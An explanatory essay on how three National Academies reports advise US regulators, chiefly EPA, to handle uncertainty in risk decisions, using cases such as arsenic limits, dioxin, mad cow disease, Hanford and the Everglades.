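# National Academies advice on uncertainty in regulatory risk decisions, and its use where experts disagree widely, as on AI

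## The three reports and the decisions they were written for

The US National Academies are private, nonprofit societies of scholars that advise the federal government on science, engineering and medicine. Every regulator of hazards has to decide what to permit before anyone knows how much harm a hazard does, and three of the Academies' reports deal with this problem. The National Research Council, the Academies' main operating arm, published *Understanding Risk* (1996) and *Science and Decisions* (2009). The Institute of Medicine, then their health branch, published *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013). All three reports grew out of disputes over chemicals, pollution and waste. The problem is more acute for hazards with no record of harm, such as a catastrophe caused by AI.

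### How an agency decides

Most of these disputes centre on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates what Americans breathe, drink and otherwise absorb from their surroundings. Congress first passes a statute that sets which considerations the agency can weigh. The agency's staff then carry out a risk assessment, an organised estimate of what harm may occur, how likely it is and how severe it would be. Finally, an official decides what to do about the risk, a stage known as risk management.

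Statutes differ a good deal in what they let that official consider. The table summarizes the main cases the Institute of Medicine committee set out.

| EPA's decision | What EPA weighs | What EPA must ignore |
|---|---|---|
| National air quality standards | Public health, with an adequate margin of safety | Cost and feasibility (the states may weigh these when they plan how to comply) |
| Listing a substance as a hazardous air pollutant | Whether it may reasonably be expected to harm health or the environment | Cost and technical feasibility |
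| Emission limits for a listed pollutant | The largest achievable reduction, its cost, its energy use and its side effects | – |
| The health goal for a drinking-water contaminant | The level with no known health effects, plus a margin of safety | Cost |
| The enforceable limit for that contaminant | Feasibility, costs and health benefits, including those that nobody can quantify | – |

Presidents have added to this by executive order. Agencies must compare costs and benefits for certain rules unless the statute forbids it.

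The legal setting also determines which gaps in knowledge matter. If only health counts, an uncertain estimate of what a filter will cost cannot change the standard. Once cost counts, that estimate may matter as much as the toxicology. (The Institute of Medicine committee thought a look at the other factors worthwhile even under a health-only statute, since several options may protect health and differ in what else they do.)

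None of these laws requires EPA to wait for proof. Congress wrote of margins of safety and of "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result", which suggests that it expected some uncertainty to remain. A federal appeals court agreed in 1980, when it upheld one of EPA's air quality standards. According to the Institute of Medicine committee, the judges held that Congress had told the head of EPA to use his judgment "precisely to permit him to act in the face of uncertainty".

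### The four steps of a risk assessment

The standard method for the staff's part of the work comes from an earlier National Research Council report, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known in the field as the Red Book. Congress mandated the study to make the science behind rules on carcinogens more reliable and objective. The Red Book committee separated assessing a risk from managing it, so that an official's preferences would not influence the estimate, and divided the assessment into four steps. Arsenic in drinking water, which the Institute of Medicine committee examined in detail, illustrates each step.

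1. In hazard identification, assessors establish what kinds of harm a substance can do. For arsenic they settled on cancers of the bladder and lung.
2. In dose-response assessment, they estimate how the harm changes with the dose. EPA used a study of people in southwestern Taiwan whose water contained arsenic. Americans drink far less of it, so EPA had to extend the relationship downwards, below the doses in the study. It compared estimates from ten statistical models and chose one that did not make the curve bend in a way for which biology gave no reason.
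3. In exposure assessment, they work out how much of the substance people actually take in. EPA ran a simulation that drew water intakes at random from a realistic spread, by age, sex and weight, and it corrected for the large amount of water that the Taiwanese population took in through cooking.
4. In risk characterization, they put the first three steps together and state how much harm to expect at a given exposure, and how sure they are of it.

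After the fourth step, the regulator still has to decide what to do. EPA's arsenic limit had stood at 50 micrograms per litre since the 1970s, and in January 2001 the agency lowered it to 10. Three months later, under a new administration, it announced a delay and asked the Academies to look at the science again. The second review estimated the cancer risk at 3, 5, 10 and 20 micrograms per litre and, as the Institute of Medicine committee notes, left EPA to decide which risk was acceptable after considering costs and other factors. The reviewers thought the risks were greater than EPA had estimated in January, but in October EPA confirmed the limit of 10.

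Extensive, careful work on uncertainty changed the estimate but not the limit. The request for a second review came with a change of government, even though the first review had already described and quantified the uncertainties. The Institute of Medicine committee took the episode as evidence that some uncertainties are too small to affect the choice and that politics plays a part in EPA's decisions.

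### Who wrote the three reports, and why

By the 1990s the four steps were routine, but disputes continued. The National Research Council's Committee on Risk Characterization, whose report was edited by Paul C. Stern and Harvey V. Fineberg, set out to advise federal agencies and others on risk characterization, the last of the steps. Its original task was based on the assumption that officials and the public could not use what scientists knew until someone put it into usable form. The committee rejected that assumption. Its report pointed out that the public is content to leave airline and drug safety to institutions whose technology few people understand, but distrusts the experts on radioactive waste, toxic chemicals and hazardous facilities, a difference that better summaries would not explain or remove.

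The committee's example was dioxin, a highly toxic contaminant. In 1994 EPA finished a $6 million reassessment of its health risks. The summary alone ran to 96 pages and tried to condense an estimated $1 billion worth of research, but the reassessment did not settle how dangerous dioxin is at low doses. The committee's more serious criticism was that an answer might not have helped much. People deciding where to put a waste incinerator have to consider many chemicals besides dioxin and many harms besides cancer, and the neighbours may care most about why their town, which already has several toxic sites, should get another.

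The 1996 report broadened the term "risk characterization" to cover the whole process that produces an understanding of the risk. The Red Book committee had used it for a closing summary that brought in no new knowledge. The 1996 committee wanted the decision at hand to drive the process from the start. It also wanted technical analysis to alternate with structured discussion among experts, officials and the people affected, an arrangement it called the analytic-deliberative process.

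*Science and Decisions* had a narrower origin. EPA's National Center for Environmental Assessment asked for it, and the National Research Council set up a Committee on Improving Risk Analysis Approaches Used by the EPA. The problem this time was delay, with many assessments taking 10 to 20 years. EPA had been assessing trichloroethylene, a degreasing solvent and the most common organic contaminant in American groundwater, since the 1980s, and formaldehyde since 1997. It did not expect to finish either assessment before 2010. Meanwhile, officials kept making decisions about these substances without a finished assessment, and nobody could say whether those decisions protected health.

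The 2009 committee kept the Red Book's four steps and mainly changed what comes before them. It said an agency should first list the actions open to it, then commission an assessment that compares them in only as much detail as the choice requires. The committee built this into a framework of three phases: problem formulation, assessment and management. It also held that finishing on time is as important as a precise estimate, and sometimes more so, which the trichloroethylene case makes hard to dispute.

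The third report answers another request from EPA, which wanted guidance on managing risks under uncertainty and on explaining that uncertainty to officials and the public. The Institute of Medicine convened a Committee on Decision Making Under Uncertainty, led by Frank A. Sloan, an economist at Duke University. The committee worried that uncertainty had become a reason to put decisions off. It observed that people argued for more research before acting, even when the research might take longer than the decision could wait, or might turn up new uncertainties as it resolved old ones.

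Sloan's committee extended the advice to uncertainty about costs and available technology. Earlier advisers had concentrated on uncertainty in the estimates of harm to health, and EPA had become good at analysing it. Hardly anyone had examined the cost and technology estimates in the same way, although these can determine a decision just as easily. Sloan made this the central message in the preface to the Institute of Medicine report. The committee also matched methods of analysis to kinds of uncertainty, and treated "deep" uncertainty, which research is unlikely to reduce before the decision is due, as a separate kind.

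### What force the advice has

The National Academy of Sciences' 1863 charter from Congress requires it to advise the government, but agencies have no duty to follow its advice. EPA paid for the Institute of Medicine's 2013 study, but according to a notice at the front of the report, the opinions are the authors' and not necessarily the agency's.

Advice can still spread without legal force. EPA endorsed the Red Book within a year, and in 2009 a National Research Council committee listed the Food and Drug Administration, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Departments of Defense and Energy among the bodies using some version of its framework. Getting an agency to change its habits is harder than getting it to agree in principle. Successive committees urged EPA to prefer data on the particular substance to its defaults, the standing assumptions it uses where such data are missing. EPA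 adopted the principle, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2006 that EPA was often reluctant to depart from its defaults, according to the Institute of Medicine committee.

For drinking water, the law requires EPA to report uncertainty regardless of its usual practice. In 1996 Congress amended the Safe Drinking Water Act so that EPA must publish, as far as practicable, a central estimate of the risk, the appropriate upper or lower bounds, and each significant uncertainty behind them.

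### What a probability means when there is little to count

All of these procedures end in statements about how likely some harm is, and people mean different things by such statements. On the frequency view, a probability is the share of cases in which an event happens over a long run. This definition works well for car accidents but less well for rare events, because there are few cases and conditions change as they accumulate.

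The Institute of Medicine committee gives the example of New Orleans, where the US Army Corps of Engineers designed and built levees in the 1970s and 1980s. The Corps estimated at the time that a Category 4 hurricane would occur there once in 100 years. Two very powerful storms, Betsy in 1965 and Camille in 1969, had recently struck the coast nearby, and in 2005 Katrina, close to Category 4, devastated the city. These storms make the estimate look optimistic, though they don't refute it, since none of them hit New Orleans itself as a Category 4. The committee doubted that anyone could tell in practice whether the engineers had misjudged a stable pattern of storms or the pattern had changed.

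On the other main view, called subjective or Bayesian, a probability is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects something given what they know. A person's degrees of belief must be consistent with one another and must change with the evidence according to a fixed rule. The rule is to multiply the initial probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescale the results so that they add up to one.

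Suppose a kind of storm has either a 1% or a 5% chance of occurring in any year, independent of other years, and 20 years pass without one. The chance of this is 0.99²⁰, about 82%, at the lower rate and 0.95²⁰, about 36%, at the higher rate. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now give the lower rate a probability of about 70%. Someone who initially gave the lower rate a probability of 10% should now give it about 20%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same record, but they still disagree widely because 20 years of data is too little to outweigh their different starting probabilities. With a few centuries of observations, they would very probably agree.

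Sloan's Institute of Medicine committee declined to choose between these views or a third, the classical or logical view, which derives probabilities from reasoning about the possible cases. "Without taking a side", it wrote, it took for granted that probabilities always rest on logic, data and judgment and should change as new information arrives. This is less neutral than it sounds, because a strict frequentist would not agree that judgment belongs in a probability at all. The committee also uses the Bayesian term "credible interval" when it makes a statement about a hypothesis given the data. It probably could not have avoided the Bayesian view and still been of use to EPA, which often has to act on harms that nobody has yet observed at the doses in question. When an event has never happened, there is no count for the frequency view to start from, and anyone who gives the event a probability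 is stating a degree of belief.

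## Starting from the options a regulator has

A probability of harm is useful to an agency only if it is relevant to something the agency could do, regardless of how the agency arrived at it. The second arsenic review met this test because each of its four estimates matched a limit that EPA could have adopted. The dioxin reassessment did not, and people deciding where to put an incinerator had to work out for themselves what it implied for their decision.

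The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009) turned this difference into a procedure. Traditionally, an agency that learns of a possible threat asks how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, and considers remedies only once it has an answer. Under the committee's procedure, the agency starts by identifying its options, which nearly always include doing nothing.

Starting from the options gives an assessor a clear stopping point. Research into how toxic a solvent is can go on for decades, but an assessor comparing three possible limits can stop once the comparison is clear. The committee warned that without a defined decision, assessments pick up extra work, such as elaborate uncertainty calculations, that nobody needs to make the choice.

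Starting with options can also lead a regulator to consider more of them. An agency that starts with the solvent trichloroethylene will tend to compare permitted levels of it. If the agency starts with what the solvent is used for, it can consider other ways for a factory to degrease metal. The committee took this idea from life-cycle analysis, which compares different ways of providing the same thing, such as a kilowatt-hour of electricity, from raw materials to disposal.

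Earlier advice was similar but put the options later. In 1997 a presidential and congressional commission laid out six stages, and defining the options came third, after analysing the risks. The National Research Council's 2009 committee called moving the options to the beginning its key procedural change. It observed that EPA did not routinely work this way, partly because people read the agency's statutes as restricting what it could consider.

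### A mistake that a list of options can prevent

The committee also thought listing the options would guard against misusing averages. Suppose one credible model implies that a pollutant kills 100 people a year, another implies that it is harmless, and experts give the first model a 25% probability. An assessor who must report a single number may report the weighted average of 25 deaths, although neither model predicts that. EPA could do nothing, require a filter that prevents at most 25 deaths a year, or ban the pollutant. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the options compare as follows.

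| Option | Yearly cost | Total loss if 25 people die without action | Expected loss across the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $250 million | $250 million |
| Filter | $100 million | $100 million | $287.5 million |
| Ban | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |

The filter is the worst of the three options, although it looks best on the reported average because it seems to remove the whole problem. If the pollutant is harmless, the filter wastes $100 million a year, and if the pollutant is harmful, 75 people still die.

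The National Research Council committee called this mistake "decision-making by expected value". Averaging each option's results over both models, as the last column does, is coherent, but the committee noted that it is ethically controversial. It preferred that assessors tell the official there is a 25% chance that the ban is the right choice and a 75% chance that doing nothing is. The official can then consider the consequences of each error.

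### The three phases

Problem formulation and scoping starts with a signal of harm, such as a spill or a community's complaint about a nearby plant. Officials, analysts and the people affected work out what the problem is and where it comes from. They list the options for dealing with it, decide what they would need to know to compare them, and agree on a deadline and a budget. The phase usually leaves the analysts with a set of questions to answer, but the National Research Council committee accepted that some decisions need no risk assessment. The committee also saw no reason to change how EPA approves new pesticides, because long-standing data requirements already serve the purpose of this phase.

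To answer those questions in the assessment phase, analysts first decide how much detail the decision requires, identify data gaps that could stop them, and schedule outside review. They then carry out the Red Book's four steps, estimating exposure and risk under existing conditions and under each option. Engineers have to help with these estimates, since a toxicologist cannot say how much a new filter would cut emissions. Finally, someone checks whether the results allow an official to tell the options apart. If not, the analysts return to planning. Otherwise, officials receive a comparison of the options with its main uncertainties.

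In the management phase, officials consider that comparison together with costs, technical feasibility and legal requirements. They ask what standard to judge the options by, and whether they are sure enough that one is better than doing nothing to act on it. An official who wants to prevent as much illness as possible may choose differently from one who wants to protect the most exposed people. At the end of the phase, officials make a decision, publish their reasons, including how uncertainty affected it, and plan how to carry it out and perhaps how to check whether it worked.

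### Mad cow disease

As an example of an assessment driven by a decision, the Institute of Medicine committee cites an analysis of how regulatory options would affect the risk from bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. From the early 1990s Britain had thousands of infected cattle a year, and people were developing a related brain disease. In 1998 the US Department of Agriculture commissioned a study of the danger to the United States, which led to the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis' *Evaluating the Risk of Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy in the United States* (2002). The analysts considered ways the disease might enter the country and estimated how many cattle would have it over time. In every scenario they thought foreseeable, the disease became rarer and virtually disappeared within 20 years.

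An estimate like this gives the regulator a baseline. If the disease would die out under existing controls, the case for another control depends on how many infections it would prevent in the meantime and at what cost. The department could not have learned this just from knowing that BSE is fatal and might arrive.

A baseline for infection leaves out other consequences, though. US beef exports plummeted when the disease turned up, and wider testing might have reassured foreign buyers. The department prohibited it, and a company that wanted to test its own cattle sued and lost. Anyone comparing the options only by the number of infected cattle would probably have seen little point in testing. The first phase of the 2009 framework includes a question about effects beyond health and ecosystems, which could have brought up the export problem early.

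### Uncertain costs and uncertain technology

Under the 2009 framework, analysts decide during the assessment phase how thoroughly to study uncertainty. The Institute of Medicine committee moved the start of this planning earlier, into problem formulation. It reasoned that once people know which actions are possible, they can see what is uncertain about the consequences of each. They might list the sources of uncertainty, collect ranges from published studies or sketch an event tree, a diagram that traces how a starting event could lead to a failure. How much of this work to do depends on the decision. An emergency leaves little time for it, while a severe and irreversible disease may justify a good deal.

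This planning was to include costs and technology, which were the committee's main concern. Firms spend money to comply with a regulation and public bodies spend money to enforce it, and neither amount is certain. Compliance may depend on equipment that engineers have yet to develop, and regulators know little about what firms will invest in response to a rule. Both the cost of enforcement and the benefit of the regulation depend on how much effort the agency makes, and a standard that nobody enforces may achieve nothing. Effects on jobs and the wider economy are even harder to predict, and experts disagree about them even when they use similar models.

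Statutes that call for the "best available" technology raise a similar problem. Some equipment is already in use at a known cost, while other equipment has only been shown to work in principle. Before EPA can call unproven equipment available, someone has to judge how likely it is to work in practice, how soon, and how well.

All this can make the options hard to tell apart. If an analyst plots each option as a point on a graph of cost against health effect, one may look clearly better. Once the analyst adds realistic ranges for both, the options often overlap. The committee admitted that such a graph rarely yields a simple solution, but thought officials should see it anyway.

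Three of the Institute of Medicine committee's recommendations address this:

- Recommendation 2 asks EPA to develop methods for describing uncertainty in technological and economic factors, and to have other experts review the methods when they influence a decision.
- Recommendation 3 asks for a plain account of the uncertainties in any cost–benefit analysis, even one that the statute doesn't require. The committee had found the existing accounts arcane and hard to locate.
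- Recommendation 4 asks EPA to carry out or fund research on how accurate its past assessments of technology, costs and benefits proved to be. The committee suggested that outside analysts might do this with less bias.

Recommendation 4 may be the most useful in practice. Firms have records of what they actually spent to comply with a rule, which researchers can compare with the forecast, whereas nobody can count the cancers that a rule prevented.

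The clean-up of the Hanford Site in Washington State shows how badly a forecast about technology can go wrong. Hanford made plutonium for American nuclear weapons for more than 40 years. *A Short History of Waste Management at the Hanford Site* (Gephart, 2010) reports that it holds more nuclear waste than any other site in the Western Hemisphere. In 1989 the Department of Energy, EPA and Washington State signed an agreement that allowed about 30 years for the clean-up.

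Probably no one could have shown at the time that 30 years would be enough. About a decade later, a National Academies committee found that the knowledge and technology to deal with Hanford's most difficult problems did not yet exist. Regulatory agreements set the schedule, and the necessary science might not be ready in time. The committee thought this might have led the department to prioritize the wrong research. By then the department expected the clean-up to last until at least 2046 and cost more than $85 billion.

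A separate National Academies review criticized the options in the plan for Hanford's underground waste tanks because they left out promising technologies, such as barriers in the ground to contain the waste. Some of these technologies may already have been under development elsewhere in the Department of Energy.

A fixed date may still have helped, because it gave the state something to enforce. But in 2010, as Gephart reported, most of the site's radioactive waste was still in tanks or storage facilities, and waste management and clean-up cost nearly $2 billion a year. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory have since proposed a different approach for Hanford's Central Plateau, according to a news release (PNNL, 2022). Managers would set interim goals, work on the largest uncertainties first and re-evaluate the remedy as they learned more.

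### Objections and replies

People who list options before studying the hazard may miss the best one, and powerful groups may keep inconvenient options off the list. The National Research Council committee conceded that the framework would not cure unequal influence, but replied that officials can already narrow the choice quietly by asking assessors to evaluate one control chosen in advance. It wanted EPA to answer every suggested option in writing, either by analysing it or by explaining why another option is better in every respect. Where a statute rules options out, EPA could at least use the exercise to show what is lost by excluding them. The Institute of Medicine report likewise advises against narrowing the options too early. These measures don't help with options that nobody has thought of yet, so the list has to stay open during the assessment.

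Some problems also turn out to be too small to need a remedy, so work on options for them is wasted. The 2009 committee replied that EPA could still do a quick assessment just to find out how large a problem is.

Listing the options first may also weaken the Red Book's separation of assessment from management, since assessors who know the options may learn which one their superiors prefer. The National Research Council committee kept the separation of roles, but it thought people had misread the Red Book as saying that assessors should not know what decision their work was for. It argued that keeping assessors ignorant gives little protection, since a manager can still order them to make the risk look smaller. It proposed written records of assumptions and judgments, and a yearly independent review of selected decisions with a public report. These safeguards would probably expose a direct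 order, but they would do less about an analyst who leans towards the preferred option without being asked.

The committee's answer on delay is less convincing. Critics might say that comparing many options takes longer than studying one hazard, and that the uncertainties may be too large to tell the options apart. The committee expected each further option to take little extra time once analysts had built a model for one. That seems right for several limits on the same pollutant, which differ only in the dose, but doubtful for options that differ in kind. If a solvent is replaced with another chemical, for example, the new chemical needs its own toxicology. If the uncertainties are too large to tell the options apart, the committee said, the choice must rest on other considerations or more research is necessary. More research would bring back the delay that the framework was supposed to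 reduce. The committee itself attributed slow assessments partly to political priorities and scientific controversy, which a better-framed question may not remove.

### What EPA adopted

The idea of planning before assessing was already familiar at EPA by 2009. Its 1998 guidelines on ecological risk called for managers and assessors to agree on goals, scope and timing first, and attributed many failed assessments to poor problem formulation. But EPA applied the idea unevenly. According to a timeline in the National Research Council report, EPA's 2005 guidelines on carcinogens did not discuss planning or problem formulation. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office found that EPA was planning its assessments more than before but still needed to plan them better.

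In 2014 EPA issued its *Framework for Human Health Risk Assessment to Inform Decision Making*, which adopted much of the 2009 advice. Under the framework, planning, scoping and problem formulation come before the assessment, and assessments should suit the decisions they are meant to inform.

It is much less clear whether the 2014 framework changed any decisions. The National Research Council committee had suggested that EPA apply the whole procedure to a few important problems and record how the conclusions differed from those of the older approach. Without such comparisons, it is hard to separate the effect of a framework from that of a new statute, a new administration or better data. The committee's examples, on electricity generation, drinking water and the solvent methylene chloride, aren't evidence either way, because they are stylized illustrations of how a decision might go.

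## Combining analysis with deliberation

Listing the options first leaves open who draws up the list and who decides which consequences count. *Understanding Risk* argues that technical staff should not settle these questions alone. Its central proposal, the analytic-deliberative process, therefore applies to every step that leads to a decision.

The National Research Council committee used "analysis" to mean answering questions of fact with rigorous, repeatable methods that meet the standards of an expert community. This includes toxicology, economics, survey research and the study of legal precedent. Deliberation is any process in which people raise issues and consider them together. They may exchange views, bargain or try to persuade each other, and they need not reach agreement. Scientists also deliberate, for instance when the reviewers of a paper argue about whether its method supports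 its conclusion.

The committee objected to agencies' usual practice of inviting comments only after experts finish their analysis. By then the analysts have already chosen which harms to study and which assumptions to make, and people may object to these choices more than to the final numbers. The committee wanted officials and scientists to discuss the choices earlier with the "interested and affected parties", such as local residents, firms, unions and environmental groups. It thought an agency should start by asking how to involve people rather than whether to, though it did not want everyone involved in everything.

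### A rule for drinking water

An EPA-sponsored negotiation shows how analysis and deliberation fit together. Waterworks use disinfectants, mainly chlorine, to kill microbes, but the disinfectants react with natural organic matter in the water to form by-products that can cause cancer. EPA brought together representatives of the main interest groups to advise it on a rule. *Integrating Analysis and Deliberation*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 1996 report, describes their work step by step.

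The first step is to formulate the problem. An earlier EPA report had treated it as a trade-off between two risks, because cutting the by-products could leave more microbes in the water. On that view, EPA's job was to set maximum levels for the by-products. Some negotiators argued instead that if less organic matter got into the water, waterworks would need less disinfectant and could avoid the trade-off.

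The second step, designing the process, determines who takes part and how they can request analysis. Here a technical advisory committee supported the negotiators from the start and organised a workshop where 23 specialists presented the range of scientific opinion on health risks, treatment technology, costs and models.

The third step is to select the options and outcomes to compare. The trade-off view led to options that set various maximum levels, while the other view led to options for protecting watersheds and filtering out organic matter before treatment. In open discussions with a professional facilitator, the negotiators also agreed on what an acceptable rule should achieve. Their list included health protection, fairness, the needs of especially vulnerable people, and affordability.

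The fourth step is to gather and interpret information. New data suggested that protecting watersheds would not be enough without some limit on contaminants. The specialists returned to answer questions as they came up.

The last step, synthesis, here consisted of talks backed by written reports. The negotiators never agreed on which view of the problem was right, but they could judge draft rules against their shared list. They proposed a pollution-prevention rule as well as maximum levels, which nobody had expected. Prevention had got onto the agenda through discussion, and analysis had shown that it would not be enough by itself.

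Unfortunately, one important interested party had stayed out of the negotiation. It went to the US Senate instead and obtained amendments in its favour that overrode parts of the negotiated result.

A synthesis can also leave experts' disagreements visible. The National Research Council committee described a model by Ortwin Renn and his colleagues that had been used in several Western European decisions, including some about where to put waste facilities. Interest groups first list the outcomes they care about, and the organisers keep every item. Experts then estimate how each option would affect each outcome, alternating between individual estimates and group discussion. They report their numbers in writing, and those who disagree explain their reasons on video. Finally, panels of randomly selected citizens watch the videos, question the experts and recommend a decision, without being asked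 to agree on the science. The committee found the model promising, but agencies had used it too rarely for the committee to recommend it confidently.

### What deliberation is supposed to find out

Deliberation can supply local knowledge that the analysts lack. Farm workers, for example, know how people actually apply a pesticide, and therefore how much gets on their skin. A commentator in Human Ecology Review (1998), which ran a forum on the 1996 report, gives a more striking example. After the Chernobyl accident, British government experts predicted how long radioactive fallout would affect sheep pastures. They assumed alkaline clay soil, but the farmers knew that most of the local soil was acid peat, from which plants take up radioactive caesium very differently. The resulting policy was disastrous for the farmers. A conversation with them might have prevented this at almost no cost.

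Deliberation can also uncover harms that analysts have left out. Studies of the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada concentrated on health. Many Nevadans also wanted to know how it would affect the local economy, and thought it unfair to choose a state with no nuclear power plants. More precise estimates of cancer risk would not have addressed either concern.

In another case, the Florida Power Corporation was looking for a site for a coal-fired power station. An advisory group of community leaders asked the company to favour places near land that people had already disturbed, to spare pristine areas. The company's experts had not included this criterion in their first list, but it strongly influenced the choice as the company narrowed 172 candidate areas to one preferred site and two alternates.

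Finally, deliberation can show what a dispute is about. People may interpret the same data differently, see the problem differently or want different things. One town may see its waste problem as a shortage of landfill space, while its neighbours see it as a failure to recycle. Further research may settle how fast a landfill leaks, but it probably won't settle whether the town should produce less waste. Knowing which kind of dispute it faces helps an agency decide whether another study is worth paying for.

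### The Everglades and Hanford

The National Research Council committee's South Florida case was a project on the future of the Everglades, a wetland that had lost half its area to drainage, farming and settlement. More than 100 natural and social scientists took part under the US Man and the Biosphere Program. According to the committee, they found that the region had enough water for cities, farms and wildlife except in severe droughts, but that drainage canals sent most of it straight to the sea. The main problem was therefore storing water rather than dividing a scarce supply.

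The scientists compared three scenarios. The first used only wetlands that were already publicly owned, and the second added nearby private wetlands. They judged both too small to sustain the ecosystem. The third was large enough because it also drew on former wetlands, including parts of a 280,000-hectare farming area that mostly grew sugar and generated about $1.2 billion a year in economic activity.

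The affected people did not attend, but social scientists who had worked with local groups spoke for them when the project planned its analysis. As a result, the analysts studied social and economic effects as well as ecological ones, and this changed the conclusions. The scientists decided that a public purchase of the whole farming area would harm the local communities too much, and looked for ways to store water there while some sugar production continued. They also found that sugar was probably the best crop for the Everglades, since vegetables release perhaps ten times as much nutrient pollution.

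Whether the process would have satisfied the people it was meant to represent is less clear. Discussions to reach a shared view of the problem began only after the scientists had developed their options. The committee acknowledged that people might see the project as run by elites, and thought it was too early to tell whether South Florida would accept its vision.

At Hanford, the former plutonium site, the affected parties took part themselves. The Department of Energy wanted help planning an environmental impact assessment, so it worked with EPA, two states and the region's county and tribal governments to list possible members for a working group on future uses of the site. The group spent considerable time agreeing on a common base of information. It then developed scenarios linking each possible land use to the clean-up it would require, held public meetings and consulted the communities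 its members represented.

The working group gave the department a set of outcomes tied to particular land uses to study in the impact assessment. It asked for different analyses depending on whether an area might later become farmland. This makes sense because people who eat crops grown on contaminated soil may be exposed in ways that warehouse workers are not. A single estimate of the site's risk would have hidden that difference.

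Hanford's clean-up deadline was set through deliberation with too little analysis. The National Research Council committee quoted an explanation that 30 years "seemed like a reasonable length of time", and thought a study of technical feasibility might have led to a more realistic commitment.

### The trouble with a single number

Cost–benefit analysis converts deaths, illnesses and other effects into money so that an official can add them up. Related methods use an index of health or a weighted score instead. The committee valued these methods because they force analysts to consider several kinds of harm and make trade-offs visible. It worried that an agency might base its decision on the total alone.

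Every such total contains value judgments. Suppose a policy would prevent 100 deaths 50 years from now. At a yearly discount rate of 3%, these count as about 23 deaths today, and at 7% as about 3. An agency cannot use toxicology to choose the rate, but the choice may determine whether the policy looks worthwhile. Analysts must also decide whether a child's death counts the same as an adult's, and how to weigh damage to a habitat against lost jobs. Some concerns, such as whether people consented to a risk, may not fit into the calculation at all.

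The National Research Council committee warned agencies against using these methods as a substitute for discussing conflicting values. It recognized that agencies may be tempted to do so because a standard calculation is convenient and easy to defend in court. It also quoted a group of economists led by Kenneth Arrow, who had concluded that cost–benefit analysis is "neither necessary nor sufficient for designing sensible public policy".

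The committee wanted the parties to agree in advance, particularly in controversial cases, on which simplifying methods to use, if any, and for what purpose. The parties should then be able to question the analysts and ask them to repeat the calculation with other assumptions. The committee said that to judge complex techniques, ordinary people need to understand the value judgments but not all of the mathematics. In the example above, people can have a sensible opinion about how much future deaths should count without knowing how to build the model.

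### How much deliberation a decision needs

An agency that did all this for every permit could not keep up with its work. The National Research Council committee expected most decisions to need little more effort than they already received. It distinguished five common situations.

| Situation | Example | Suggested approach |
|---|---|---|
| A unique decision with wide impact | A national repository for nuclear waste | Extensive analysis, with broad participation or representation at every step |
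| A repeated decision with wide impact | Siting a power plant | A partly standard procedure, with more discussion where a case is likely to be controversial |
| A routine decision with narrow impact | A permit to release small amounts of waste | A fixed routine that a broad group helps to design, with appeals and periodic review |
| A general assessment of a hazard | The health risks of dioxin | As much care as for a unique decision, although the affected parties are harder to identify |
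| A policy on how to analyse risks | Choosing a dose-response model | Special efforts to involve people who may not realise that the policy affects them |

The agency makes a "diagnosis" of what a case requires. It considers the hazard, the state of knowledge, the law, the purpose of the decision, the people affected, and its own time and money. It then drafts a process and revises the draft once the parties have seen it. Warning signs of controversy include low trust in the agency, a dreaded hazard, and a clear split between those who would benefit and those who would not.

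Trust can make broad participation less necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aircraft accidents, relies mainly on experts from the affected organisations and takes no formal input from the public, yet its conclusions are widely accepted. The committee cautioned that one or two embarrassing decisions could quickly change this.

### Cost, delay and organised interests

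The National Research Council committee accepted that broad deliberation could cost more, take longer and give anyone who benefits from delay an excuse to ask for another study. But it argued that narrow processes also cause delay, because people whose concerns an agency has ignored will attack the technical analysis or go to court. Talking to them early may be cheaper than repeating the work. To prevent stalling, the committee suggested that participants agree at the start on budgets, deadlines and rules for closing a discussion, such as a majority vote.

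This reply is plausible for cases like Yucca Mountain, where a narrow analysis had failed to end the dispute, but it is less persuasive as a general claim about cost. The committee did not compare similar decisions made with and without broad deliberation, so its expectation of savings rests largely on experience and case studies.

Organised interests are a harder problem. Open invitations favour groups that already have staff and money, so the committee recommended paying for travel and expert help for groups that lack them. Pritikin (1998), in *A Citizen's View*, asked professionals to attend meetings at times and places convenient to the public, and to regard its members as equal partners. But money and convenient meetings cannot stop a powerful group from bypassing the process, as the drinking-water negotiation showed.

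California had a similar experience when it tried to rank its environmental risks. The state agency first kept its technical committees largely separate from those on social questions. After participants complained, it allowed more exchange between them, and the analysts paid more attention to who bore the risks. Some trade organisations then accused the project of replacing science with "values, opinions, fears, and anxieties", and the governor rejected its approach. The broader discussion had improved the analysis by the National Academies committee's standards, but also gave opponents a reason to dismiss it.

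Agencies can also use participation to win back trust without changing much. *The 'bolt-on' approach to participation* (2001) criticizes a tendency to treat public concern as the problem and look for methods that produce consensus, instead of examining the limits of expert risk assessment. This is a fair warning about how agencies might apply the 1996 advice, although that advice does not require consensus and calls for outsiders to check the experts' assumptions.

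### Raffensperger's critique and Stern's reply

Carolyn Raffensperger of the Science and Environmental Health Network made the main critique in the Human Ecology Review forum. She welcomed the 1996 report but wanted to go further. She thought risk assessment might be suitable for deciding which polluted site to clean up first, but was a poor way to decide whether to introduce a new chemical. She argued that it could not have predicted what chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would do to the atmosphere. In 1974 chemists did predict that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, but by then industry had been making them for decades.

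Raffensperger preferred to compare alternatives that might avoid the risk, and to follow the precautionary principle, which calls for caution when serious harm is possible and the science is uncertain. She also wanted scientists to work with the public as fellow learners rather than as the experts in charge. She thought the committee had justified public participation mainly on the grounds that it improves policy, and had not fully explained how it improves science.

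Paul Stern, who had co-edited the report, replied that she had misread it on two points. He said the committee had warned against relying on any single technique and had not assumed that risk assessment was the only tool. It had argued at length that participation improves knowledge, for example by correcting unrealistic assumptions about exposure. He agreed that agencies should examine their decision rules, including the precautionary principle, and proposed that scientists and the public do this together.

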